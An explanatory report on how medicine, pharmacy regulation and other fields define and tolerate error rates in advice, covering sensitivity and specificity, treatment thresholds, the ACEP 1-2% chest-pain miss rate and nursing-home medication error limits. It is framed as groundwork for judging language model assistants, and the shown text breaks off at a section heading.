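# How societies have set tolerable error rates for professional and automated advice, and what this implies for language model assistants

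## What counts as an error, and what it means to tolerate a rate of them

Doctors, pharmacists, financial advisers and tax preparers all give some wrong advice. Governments license or supervise most of these occupations, and courts, inspectors and professional bodies deal with the mistakes. They cannot close a profession just because its members sometimes err, so each works with some idea of how much wrong advice is too much, though few have stated it as a number. People now also take questions about symptoms, medicines, pensions and tax to language model assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language. Anyone deciding how often an assistant may be wrong can start from what societies have accepted from human advisers and older software.

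An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, such as doses, prescriptions, client files or answers. Health care has a standard definition of error, which the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US council of health organisations, repeats in its *Statement Opposing the Criminalization of Errors in Healthcare*. The definition covers both a sound plan carried out badly and a plan that was wrong from the start. A pharmacist who knows the right dose but types another makes the first kind of error, and one who confidently recommends the wrong drug makes the second. Either kind counts even if it harms no one, as when a client ignores wrong advice. A bad outcome does not make sound advice an error.

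### One adviser, 1,000 questions

Suppose an adviser on a health helpline answers 1,000 questions in a month. Fifty are urgent, meaning that the caller should see a doctor that day, and the other 950 can wait. The adviser either flags a question as urgent or tells the caller to wait. Afterwards a panel of doctors goes through the record and sorts it like this:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
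| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Told to wait | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The ten urgent callers whom the adviser told to wait are misses, or false negatives. The 38 whom the adviser sent to a doctor unnecessarily are false alarms, or false positives. Together they make 48 errors in 1,000 answers, an error rate of 4.8%. Somebody with chest pain would care more about the error rate among callers who needed a doctor, which is one in five.

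Sensitivity and specificity measure accuracy separately for cases that need action and cases that don't. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that the adviser flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases needing no action that the adviser does not flag, here 912 out of 950, or 96%.

The same errors can be accurately reported as very different rates, depending on the denominator. The ten misses are 20% of urgent questions, 1% of all questions and 1.1% of the calls that ended in advice to wait. The 38 false alarms are only 4% of the non-urgent questions, but they are 49% of the flags, so almost half the people the helpline sends to the clinic did not need to go. If the 1,000 questions came from 200 people and the errors fell on 44 of them, 22% of callers got at least one wrong answer.

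Error rates in real records also depend on the unit used to count them. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* reports 492 medication errors, which is 10 for every 100 orders or 780 for every 100 admissions. In *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined 61 studies and found errors in 28% of prescriptions, 32% of administered doses and 54% of patients. They warn readers not to compare the three figures, because each uses a different unit.

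Combining misses and false alarms into one error rate also hides which kind of error an adviser tends to make. A second adviser who missed two urgent callers and raised 46 false alarms would also have made 48 errors, but most people would much rather call that one. An adviser who told every caller to wait would miss all 50 urgent cases and still have an error rate of 5.0%, barely worse than the first adviser's 4.8%. The combined rate also depends on how many questions are urgent. If urgent questions rose from 50 to 200 in the thousand, the first adviser would make 40 misses and 32 false alarms, raising the error rate to 7.2% with no change in sensitivity or specificity.

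The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical tests in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). It asks manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity together and discourages them from relying on overall agreement alone. In its worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition, and the test misses seven of them and falsely flags one person who doesn't have it. The overall error rate is 3.6%, but the test misses 13.7% of the people who are ill. With only 51 ill people, the estimate of sensitivity is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%, compared with 96.7% to 99.9% for specificity. Urgent cases are usually scarce, so studies tend to give the least precise estimates of the error rate that matters most to the people at risk.

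Errors also differ in gravity. Suppose that three of the helpline's ten misses put the caller in danger of substantial harm and the other seven caused a day or two of discomfort. The three serious errors occurred on 0.3% of all questions, or 6% of the urgent ones, and a regulator might reasonably care about them more than about the remaining 45 errors combined.

An error count can be a poor measure of danger. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* found 11,168 prescribing errors in 1,923 hospital admissions, or 5.8 per admission. Nearly three quarters were procedural, such as an unclear or incomplete order. Clinical errors came to about 1.5 per admission, and the researchers graded severity separately. Error rates also depend on whether badly timed doses count as errors. Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Administration Errors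 in Hospital Inpatients*, reviewed studies in which an observer followed nurses on their rounds. The median error rate was 10.5% without badly timed doses and 25.2% with them, though the second figure rests on fewer studies, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

### Who holds the right answers, and what else the caller could have done

All of these rates depend on the panel of doctors. The panel provides what the FDA calls a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. The FDA acknowledges that opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method qualifies. Where no such standard exists, it tells manufacturers to report only how closely the new test agrees with another method, not its sensitivity, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. Advice often lacks a reference standard too. On an unsettled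 point of tax law, or on whether a cautious widow should hold shares, there may be nothing to check an answer against except the opinion of other advisers.

The reference standard establishes how often an adviser is right. Whether that is good enough depends partly on the comparator, which is whatever the user would otherwise have relied on. Suppose an adviser misses ten urgent cases in 50. Callers who would otherwise have rung a helpline that misses 15 are better off, while those who would have gone to a doctor who misses four are worse off. Others would have asked a neighbour or done nothing. The same error rate can therefore be a gain for one group of callers and a loss for another, and counting errors more precisely will not change that.

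### What happens, what a profession accepts, and what brings a penalty

People use "error rate" for largely unrelated figures. The observed rate is what studies find in practice, whether or not anyone has approved it. A profession may also declare some rate acceptable, and there may be a tolerance, which is the rate above which a regulator, court, profession or buyer acts.

In medication, the observed error rate can be far from the rate considered acceptable. The hospital studies that Berdot and colleagues reviewed found errors in about one dose in ten. NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates* gives the council's belief that no incidence of medication errors is acceptable. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, another US safety body, takes the same position in *Why Benchmarking Error Rates Is Never a Good Measure of Performance*. US nursing homes, however, are inspected under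 a federal rule, set out in the *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2017), that requires an error rate below 5% and separately forbids significant errors. Because hospitals and nursing homes are different settings, these figures do not measure a gap within one institution, and none of them can be taken as the error rate society accepts in giving medicines.

An observed error rate is not evidence that anyone agreed to tolerate it, because nobody may have counted the errors before. The rate also depends on how people look for errors. NCC MERP points out that an organisation that rewards staff for reporting mistakes will record more of them than one that punishes the staff involved, and that voluntary reports catch far fewer errors than active surveillance does. The council concludes that comparing organisations by their error rates has no value. This is persuasive for rates based on voluntary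 reports, but less so when inspectors directly observe doses being given.

A profession can call every error unacceptable while its regulator acts only above a threshold, because tolerating a risk is different from accepting it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated the country's nuclear plants, drew this distinction in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station asked for guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE describes tolerating a risk as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", in the confidence that somebody is controlling it and with a duty to reduce it further where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. HSE accordingly sorts risks into those so great that society must refuse them, those so small that no further precaution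 is necessary, and those in between, which the operator must make as low as is reasonably practicable.

On that reading, a tolerance is the error rate at which someone steps in, and advisers still have a duty to improve when they are below it. But in practice, an adviser who stays just under the limit may hear from no one, and a limit meant to trigger intervention can become a target.

### Three routes to a number

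*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorted the methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable into three groups. These were formal analysis, professional judgement and "bootstrapping", which means using historical precedent to guide new decisions. The book *Acceptable Risk* followed in 1981.

Formal analysis involves modelling the decision and calculating the best choice. The helpline's planners might decide that one miss does as much harm as fifty false alarms. If a question has probability *p* of being urgent, telling the caller to wait has an expected harm of 50 × *p*, and flagging the question has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − *p*). Flagging is better when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the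 cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%. If the planners also know something about how well the adviser can tell urgent questions from the rest, they can work out what rates of misses and false alarms to expect at that cut-off, and set the tolerance at those rates.

The method assumes that someone can list the consequences, estimate the probabilities and put every harm on one scale. The "fifty" is its weakness, because that number came from the planners' values and the arithmetic only carries it through to the result.

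Professional judgement leaves the decision to people who know the work. A group of experienced advisers might read the 48 wrong answers and say which of them a competent colleague could have given. Courts do something similar when they hold a professional to the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession. This method needs no model and handles unusual cases well. It assumes that practitioners have seen enough results of their advice to know what good practice achieves, and that they weigh harms roughly as their clients would. The second assumption is less likely to hold. HSE held that experts alone should not make the final judgement about whether a risk is tolerable, because other people have to bear it.

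Bootstrapping judges what is tolerable by the risks people already live with. If the old helpline missed 15 urgent callers in 50 for twenty years and nobody closed it, perhaps 15 in 50 is tolerable, and a new service that does no worse should pass. HSE's document relies partly on such comparisons. It lists yearly risks of death, from about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining down to 1 in 10 million for lightning, to show which levels people accept for some benefit and which they ignore.

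This assumes that the people who bore the old risk knew about it and had some choice. Callers to the old helpline very likely didn't know what it missed. If so, twenty years without complaint doesn't show that they consented. HSE also cautions that people may view two hazards with the same chance of death differently, because they dread one more or have less say in whether they face it.

Fischhoff and colleagues did not name a best method. They concluded that no single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society, because a decision about risk is always a choice between alternatives, and the answer changes with the alternatives available. They considered the choice of method political, with a message about "who should rule and what should matter". They also found that the controlling factor in many of these decisions is how people define the problem. In the helpline's case, the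 definition determines whether the record contains 48 errors, ten or three.

They were writing about technological hazards, where the feared event may be so rare that experts argue over its probability for decades. Wrong advice is common enough to count, so the facts are much easier to establish, but counting errors doesn't settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

The professions and products in the table below have mixed these routes, often without naming them. They differ first in what they count as an error.

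| Field | Unit counted | Who judges | Does a number exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | One patient's diagnosis or treatment | Courts and licensing boards, with the help of other clinicians | No general one |
| Pharmacy and medication | A prescription or a dose | Inspectors, pharmacy regulators, employers | Yes, in some settings |
| Financial advisers | A client file or a recommendation | Regulators, complaints bodies, the firm's own reviewers | Reviews produce rates; no general limit |
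| Tax preparers and tax software | A position on a return; for software, a test return | Tax authorities and courts | Yes, but as the chance that a position would stand, or as a test to pass |
| Symptom checkers | A vignette (a written case with an agreed answer) or a real patient | Device regulators, buyers, independent researchers | Measured product by product; no general limit |

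## How medicine tolerates missed diagnoses

When a missed diagnosis injures a patient, the patient can sue, and a court has to decide whether the doctor met the standard of care. The court asks whether the doctor acted reasonably with this patient, given what the doctor knew or should have found out. It doesn't apply an error rate, and the judge hears little about the other patients the doctor saw that year, most of whom presumably got the right diagnosis.

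English judges take their test for medical negligence from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, who had depression, received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

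The Bolam test comes close to letting doctors set their own legal standard of care, but the House of Lords narrowed it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. A doctor failed to come when a nurse called, and he later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, and the expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been reasonable. The Lords held that a judge need not accept an opinion just because respectable experts hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. But the Lords expected judges to reject such opinions only rarely, and they ruled against the family.

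The Supreme Court of Washington State went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling was 32 when her ophthalmologists, who had treated her for years, discovered that she had glaucoma. By then she had lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine eye-pressure tests for patients under 40, among whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. Under Bolam, the doctors would probably have won. The court held them liable anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless and the injury was grave and irreversible.

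The judges in Helling weighed the test's benefits against its drawbacks but left out false alarms. If the pressure test wrongly flags two in every hundred healthy people, finding one case among 25,000 young patients would produce about 500 false alarms, each leading to more tests and some worry. Testing may still be worthwhile to save one person's sight. Washington's legislature tried to reverse the court's decision the following year, and few courts elsewhere have followed it.

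Under the usual legal tests, a doctor can be wrong without being at fault. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with chest pain, takes a careful history, runs an electrocardiogram (ECG) and measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Everything looks normal, so the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient has a heart attack that night. The doctor has missed a diagnosis but has probably met the standard of care. A colleague who sent the same patient home without any tests would have made the same error and would probably lose in court. If the patient had only had indigestion, the colleague would have been just as careless but would have made no diagnostic error, and the patient would have no injury to sue over.

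A court does not limit how many reasonable errors a doctor may make, and in principle it tolerates no unreasonable error that causes injury. It can decide a case without knowing whether the doctor misses one heart attack in fifty or one in five. Some countries compensate injured patients regardless of fault, but these schemes determine who pays and don't set an acceptable error rate either.

### How often doctors are wrong

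Researchers' counts of diagnostic errors depend heavily on how they find the errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), a review of 279 studies. The review estimated that doctors misdiagnose 5.7% of patients in US emergency departments, or 7.4 million people in 130 million visits a year. It also estimated that 2.0% of all patients suffer some harm as a result, and 0.3% suffer serious harm.

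The overall rates behind these national estimates come from only three studies, in Canada, Spain and Switzerland. They followed 1,758 patients between them, and 5.7% of that total is about 100 people. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), the specialty's main US professional body, and other groups objected in the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) that emergency medicine is long established in the United States and that a lack of proper training elsewhere could produce more misses. They also suggested removing the 5.7% figure, according to *Several Groups Deeply Concerned About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report*. The small sample is a stronger objection than the difference in training, because the reviewers reported that most clinicians in the studies behind the harm estimates had formal training.

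A study that Skean describes in *Physician's Weekly* used hospital records instead of a panel of reviewers. The researchers took patients admitted with a cardiovascular emergency and looked for emergency visits in the preceding days that had ended in discharge. They estimated how many of these visits would have happened anyway, for unrelated reasons, and counted the excess as missed emergencies. If 100 discharges were expected and 140 occurred, the 40 extra ones would count as misses. Adding them to 960 admissions would give a miss rate of 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The actual rate was below one in 20. This method avoids arguments among reviewers, but it overlooks anyone who went home and died without reaching a hospital again.

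Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. They counted missed opportunities, meaning cases in which the available evidence should have led to the right diagnosis earlier. This measure is closer to the legal idea of fault than a count of all cases in which the first and final diagnoses differ, which would also include diseases that nobody could have recognised at the time.

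An average can also hide wide differences between hospitals. AHRQ cites a study in which the rate of missed heart attacks ranged from 0% to 29% across hospitals. Some of that spread must be chance, because small hospitals see few heart attacks, but chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

### The probability at which to act

None of these rates tells a doctor when it is reasonable to stop looking for a disease. Two physicians in Boston, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out a method for that in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Call the probability that the patient has the disease *p*. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The helpline planners weighed expected harms in the same way, with *B* at 50 and *H* at 1. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

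*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the doctor should treat when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a disease kills 15 in 100 untreated patients and 5 in 100 treated ones, so *B* is 10 deaths avoided per 100. The treatment also kills one in 200 people who didn't need it, so *H* is 0.5 deaths per 100. The threshold is 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8%. Now take 1,000 patients who each have a 3% chance of the disease. Treating them all would save three of the 30 who are ill and kill about five of the 970 who are not. Fewer patients die if the doctor treats none of them, even though 30 cases are missed and go untreated.

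In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer extended the method to cases where doctors can test before treating. Suppose a test finds 90% of the people with the disease, wrongly flags 10% of those without it, and kills one patient in 5,000. If *p* is the probability of disease, then per 100 patients, testing and treating those with positive results gains 0.9 × 10 × *p* and loses 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − *p*), plus 0.02 for the danger of the test. The gain equals the loss when *p* is about 0.8%. Below this test threshold, the patient is better off with neither test nor treatment. A safer or more accurate test lowers the threshold, so the tolerable number of misses changes with technology.

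Weighing deaths against other deaths, as in these examples, is fairly easy. It is much harder to say how many nights in hospital or anxious weeks equal one heart attack.

### Where the 2% for chest pain came from

The best documented attempt to put a number on tolerable missed diagnoses concerns chest pain. *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019) reports that chest pain brings people to US emergency departments more than seven million times a year, and that as few as one in ten of them have an acute coronary syndrome. This is a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and it includes heart attacks and unstable angina.

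For years doctors quoted a miss rate of 2% for heart attacks. The figure comes from *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2000), which analysed 10,689 patients with symptoms that suggested a heart problem at ten US hospitals. Of these, 889 were having a heart attack, and doctors mistakenly sent 19 of them home (2.1%). Doctors also discharged 22 of the 966 patients with unstable angina (2.3%). The estimates are rough because there were so few misses, and the 95% confidence interval for heart attacks runs from 1.1% to 3.1%.

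Among patients with either condition, the odds of a mistaken discharge were 6.7 times as high for women under 55 and 2.2 times as high for nonwhite patients. Both estimates are imprecise, especially the one for younger women, but a single tolerable error rate for all patients would have hidden these differences.

The same 19 misses amount to about 0.2% of all 10,689 patients. The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern prefers this figure in First10EM's *Stress Tests Part 1* because a doctor seeing a patient with chest pain doesn't yet know whether it is a heart attack. That is reasonable at the first assessment, but a doctor about to discharge someone needs the risk among people sent home, and the 10,689 include patients who were admitted. If half had gone home, the risk for each of them would have been nearer 0.4%. Specialists have confused these groups in print, as when Weinstock, Pallaci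 and colleagues (2021) described all 10,689 patients as discharged in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*.

A second 2% figure comes from *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline et al., 2005), which used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a test threshold of 2.0%. Kline and colleagues reasoned that below that probability of acute coronary syndrome, a doctor could forgo a formal work-up. They judged the threshold consistent with published studies, in which 0.5% to 3.1% of patients had the syndrome within 30 days of a negative work-up. This comparison shows that the threshold was realistic, but not that patients would agree to it.

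Other estimates of the tolerable error rate came from asking doctors. MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain* reports a talk by John Nagurney of Massachusetts General Hospital, who had noticed that the literature treated 1% as acceptable without evidence that practising physicians agreed. He and his colleagues interviewed 31 physicians at two Harvard-affiliated hospitals. Sixteen accepted 1% to 2%, and another eight accepted 1% to 5%. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed clinicians more widely in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*. Later researchers usually take a stricter limit, less than 1%, from surveys of emergency physicians.

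### A professional body picks a number

In June 2018, the board of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) approved a policy on suspected acute coronary syndrome in patients whose first ECG does not show the kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. ACEP asserted that most patients and providers would accept a missed diagnosis rate of 1% to 2%, measured as major adverse cardiac events within 30 days (death from heart disease, a heart attack, or a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery). It also warned that false-positive tests can cause harm.

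*How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018), published in the college's official publication, ACEP Now, explains the committee's reasoning. According to the article, most emergency physicians aim to miss fewer than 1%, but once the risk is down to 2%, it is questionable whether more testing does more good than harm. The committee considered 2% "a more realistic expectation". A slide in *ACEP Clinical Policy* by Tomaszewski, the policy's lead author, lists 0% as "what we really want", 1% as "what we accept", 2% as roughly the test threshold and 5% as what some patients accept. The slide cites the journal article in which Kline and colleagues published their calculation.

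Although the numbers match, that calculation supports the policy less well than it appears to. Kline and colleagues asked whether to start a work-up. The policy mostly concerns what to do after a normal ECG and normal blood tests, when the next step might be a stress test or a scan. Each of these has its own risks and accuracy, and therefore its own threshold, and there is no reason for the thresholds all to be 2%.

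ACEP's 2% is also a share of the patients sent home, while the 2% from Pope and colleagues is a share of the patients who were ill. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain and 100 of them have an acute coronary syndrome. Doctors send 600 people home, including six of the 100. The risk among those sent home is 1%, which is within ACEP's range, but the hospital has missed 6% of the people who were ill. It could halve the 1% by seeing another 600 healthy people and sending them home, and it would still miss the same six patients.

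The miss rate also depends on what counts as an event. Many doctors use the HEART score to sort patients with chest pain, adding up points for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. In one validation study, 15 of 870 patients with low scores, or 1.7%, had a major cardiac event. According to details First10EM obtained from the study's lead researcher, only nine of the 15 had a heart attack. The one death was a suicide, and the remaining events were procedures on patients who had not had a heart attack. Six of the nine heart attacks happened on the first day, when a second blood test would probably have caught them. The other three amount to 0.3% of the patients with low scores.

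*Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* shows a similar drop. Among 926 patients whom doctors discharged by their usual methods, 2.2% had an event under a broad definition and 0.5% under one limited to deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures. The researchers defended the broad definition because a narrowed artery that needs a planned procedure may cause a heart attack later. That is reasonable if the aim is to find heart disease, but the narrower count seems more useful for deciding who can safely go home.

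### Doctors want a lower number than their college

At an emergency medicine conference in 2018, shortly before ACEP released the policy, Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues asked attendees what rate of possibly missed cardiac events they would accept when sending home an average fit person of about 50 to 60. Of the 509 who answered every question, 47% chose 0.01% or 0.1%, and 29% chose 1% or 2%. The full results are less favourable to the policy than this summary. The last column below counts everyone who chose the stated rate or a higher one, assuming that anyone who accepts a given risk also accepts a smaller one.

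| Missed cardiac events within 30 days | Clinicians choosing this rate | Share who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 72 | 100% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 169 | 86% |
| 0.25% (1 in 400) | 51 | 53% |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 67 | 43% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 118 | 29% |
| 2% (1 in 50) | 30 | 6% |
| 4% (1 in 25) | 2 | Under 1% |

Only 32 of the 509 clinicians would have accepted the upper end of ACEP's range. The claim that most providers would agree to 1% to 2% was wrong, at least for this group.

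The policy doesn't seem to have changed many minds. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) repeated the question at the 2021 conference. Half of the respondents chose 0.01% or 0.1%, and 31% chose 1% or 2%. But only 126 of the 2,187 online attendees took part, and fewer of them worked in the United States than in the first survey. The survey could easily have missed a real shift of a few percentage points.

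In a published reply to the first survey, three emergency physicians, Grock, Celedon and Hsiao, objected to its wording. They argued that "missed" implies blame, and that few doctors will say they are comfortable missing a critical diagnosis. They also doubted that clinicians who say they want a risk below one in 1,000 really keep every patient above that threshold in hospital. Their most important complaint was that a cardiac event in the following month does not necessarily mean a diagnosis was missed, since a patient with stable heart disease may appropriately have a planned procedure that counts as an event.

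Other surveys suggest that answers depend on the scenario in the question. In one, researchers asked hospital staff what chance of a missed diagnosis they would tolerate if a family member came to the emergency department. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* reports that emergency staff accepted 1% for nearly every dangerous condition listed. Perhaps they were thinking as relatives, who don't have to worry about being sued. But 1% was also the middle of five options, which ranged from 10% down to less than a millionth of 1%, and people who are unsure tend to pick the middle.

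Jerry Jones, an emergency physician, made a more basic objection in a comment under ACEP Now's article. He thought doctors should aim for zero even if they can't reach it, because aiming for 2% would produce more than 2%. He also found it unethical to talk patients into a risk he would not be comfortable with himself. Grock and colleagues, by contrast, think patients are much less averse to risk than doctors once someone explains the choice. If they are right, a doctor who insists on one in 10,000 imposes that preference on patients who might rather go home.

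### Admissions that a tolerance might prevent

Lawsuits give doctors a reason to demand a very low miss rate, which leads them to admit more patients. Missed heart attacks lead to more malpractice claims in the United States than any other condition, according to Weinstock and colleagues. The threshold formula shows how this could distort a decision. In the earlier example, treatment was worthwhile when the chance of disease was above 4.8%. If fear of a lawsuit makes the doctor weigh a miss ten times as heavily, *B* rises from 10 to 100 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. The doctor would then also treat patients whose chance of disease is between 0.5% and 4.8%, even though treatment would, on average, do them more harm than good.

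Brooker and colleagues (2015), in *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates*, tried to measure the effect at a teaching hospital in New York. According to a NEJM summary, they questioned physicians who had just decided to admit a patient with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, and collected answers on 259 of 576 such patients. In 29% of cases, or about 75 patients, the physicians said they would not have admitted the patient if a 1% to 2% miss rate had been acceptable. The study covered only one hospital, and the physicians were guessing at what they would have done. Their answers also concern the lack of an agreed limit, which may trouble even a doctor who has no fear of being sued. Weinstock and colleagues note that a doctor's comfort with risk helps explain the wide variation in practice, but that having been sued before does not necessarily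 explain it.

Researchers disagree about whether these extra admissions do any good. Weinstock and colleagues describe 7,266 patients whom hospitals admitted after normal vital signs, reassuring ECGs and two negative troponin tests. Four of them, or 0.06%, had a serious event in hospital. Grock and colleagues add that two of those events did not involve the heart and two may have resulted from the care itself. However, *Physician Variability in Management of Emergency Department Patients with Chest Pain* (Smulowitz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, in which higher admission rates were associated with fewer heart attacks and deaths. Hospitals that admit more people may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that admission protected anyone, but it is a reason for caution in applying results from carefully selected low-risk patients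 to everyone with chest pain.

ACEP's published tolerance for missed diagnoses gives doctors limited legal protection. ACEP states that its clinical policies are not intended to represent a legal standard of care. A doctor in court could still cite the policy as evidence of what reasonable colleagues do, and the Bolam test would give that evidence considerable weight. The injured patient's lawyer could reply that half of the surveyed clinicians wanted a risk at least ten times lower than the policy accepts.

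ACEP's *Final Objectives 2023-24* listed the policy among those "in development or revision", but the college doesn't appear to have issued a replacement. *Medical Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* (Koyfman and Long, 2025) still gives 1% to 2% as the college's acceptable miss rate. The policy's web page, *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, still carries the 2018 recommendations. None of the formal recommendations there sets the rate as a limit. The closest one states that a low HEART score predicts a miss rate of 0% to 2%. No one inspects hospitals against the 1% to 2% figure, and a hospital that exceeds it faces no automatic consequences.

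Researchers have also set their own tolerances in clinical trials. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* tests a faster way of ruling out heart attacks in Asia. It assumes that 3% of patients sent home under usual care will have an event, and it treats the new method as no worse if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points, a margin it justifies by clinical judgement and earlier studies. Because the new method is compared with local practice, it could pass with an event rate well above ACEP's 2%.

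### Trauma triage limits both kinds of error

Emergency services face a similar choice when they decide which injured people need a specialist trauma team. Under-triage means sending a badly injured person to a lower level of care, and over-triage means calling out the full team for someone who doesn't need it. The American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma sets a low ceiling on under-triage and a much higher one on over-triage. The committee thus openly accepts many needless call-outs to avoid leaving one badly injured person without the team.

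ACEP's figure for chest pain has no matching limit on unnecessary admissions, so a hospital could meet it by admitting nearly everyone. MDedge's report mentions an estimate that up to 80% of patients admitted to rule out an acute coronary syndrome do not have one, and hospitals have no limit for judging whether that is too many. Doctors can evidently set such a limit when asked. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, respondents aimed for a miss rate of 0.1% to 1.0% for acute coronary syndromes and also named a ceiling for unnecessary referrals.

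Part of the difference is probably due to who is responsible for the error. A trauma target applies to a whole system, and hospital reviewers can check it against injury scores calculated once the patient's injuries are known. Under-triaged patients usually still reach a hospital, where another doctor may correct the mistake. A chest pain patient goes home on one doctor's decision. If it is wrong, that doctor may be sued and have to defend the decision to a jury, which is harder than agreeing in advance that a region will miss a few cases.

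The harms of over-triage are also easier to see. Every needless call-out takes surgeons and nurses away from other patients at the time, so a trauma centre has its own reasons to limit such call-outs. An unnecessary admission for chest pain can lead to infections, falls, false-positive tests and bills, but nobody traces most of these back to the decision to admit.

Even with two limits, the choice of denominator can make a service look better than it is. Trauma centres commonly calculate under-triage by dividing the number of badly injured patients who did not get the full team by the number of all patients who did not get it. By the same method, the helpline adviser who missed one urgent caller in five has an under-triage rate of only 1.1%.

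## Numerical limits on pharmacy and medication errors

Inspectors test on site whether US nursing homes meet a limit on medication errors, and a home that fails can lose money. No inspector enforces ACEP's 1% to 2% for chest pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, sets the nursing home limit for every home that takes its patients. CMS's *Pharmacy services* (2020) requires each home to keep its medication error rate below 5% and its residents free of any significant medication error.

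The limit covers giving drugs, which is mostly nurses' work. The same regulation requires a pharmacist to review every resident's drugs at least once a month and report anything irregular, such as an excessive dose or a drug with no good reason behind it, and the home must act on the report. This review is advice, and no percentage limit applies to its errors. That is probably because anyone can compare the tablet in the cup with the doctor's order, but it takes another expert to judge whether the pharmacist should have questioned the order.

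### What the inspector counts

State inspectors measure the error rate on CMS's behalf. CMS's form, *Medication Administration Observation* (2017), requires them to watch at least 25 opportunities for error, spread over several staff, shifts and units, and to include injections, eye drops and other non-oral drugs as well as tablets. They cannot choose the residents in advance. When a nurse reaches a resident, the inspector records every drug the resident receives at that time and later compares the list with the prescriber's orders. A drug that was due but is missing from the list counts as an omission. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the total number of doses given and doses ordered but not given.

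The inspectors' guidance, *Medication Errors* (2017), defines an error as a departure from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's specifications or accepted professional standards. Much of it explains how to count difficult cases. Two tablets that make up one dose count as one opportunity for error. Vitamins and minerals count, but other dietary supplements don't. A nurse who crushes four drugs together and gives them all at once through a feeding tube has made four errors. A late or early dose is an error only if it is at least 60 minutes off schedule and could cause discomfort or danger, but giving a drug after a meal when it was ordered for before the meal is always an error.

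CMS's *Changes for Sub-Task 5E, Medication Pass Observation Protocol* (2013) told inspectors who see a mistake coming to wait until the nurse is about to make it before stepping in. If they have to step in, the dose counts as an error even though the resident never received it, but there is no error if the nurse notices in time. An apparent error may also not count once the nurse explains it. In the guidance's example, a resident receives 20 mg of a diuretic against an order for 40 mg, and the nurse then produces a newer order for 20 mg.

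Inspectors judge errors mainly against the prescriber's order, so they can count them quickly and with little argument. But they usually don't count an error when a nurse correctly gives a drug the doctor should never have prescribed.

### A rate for all errors and a ban on serious ones

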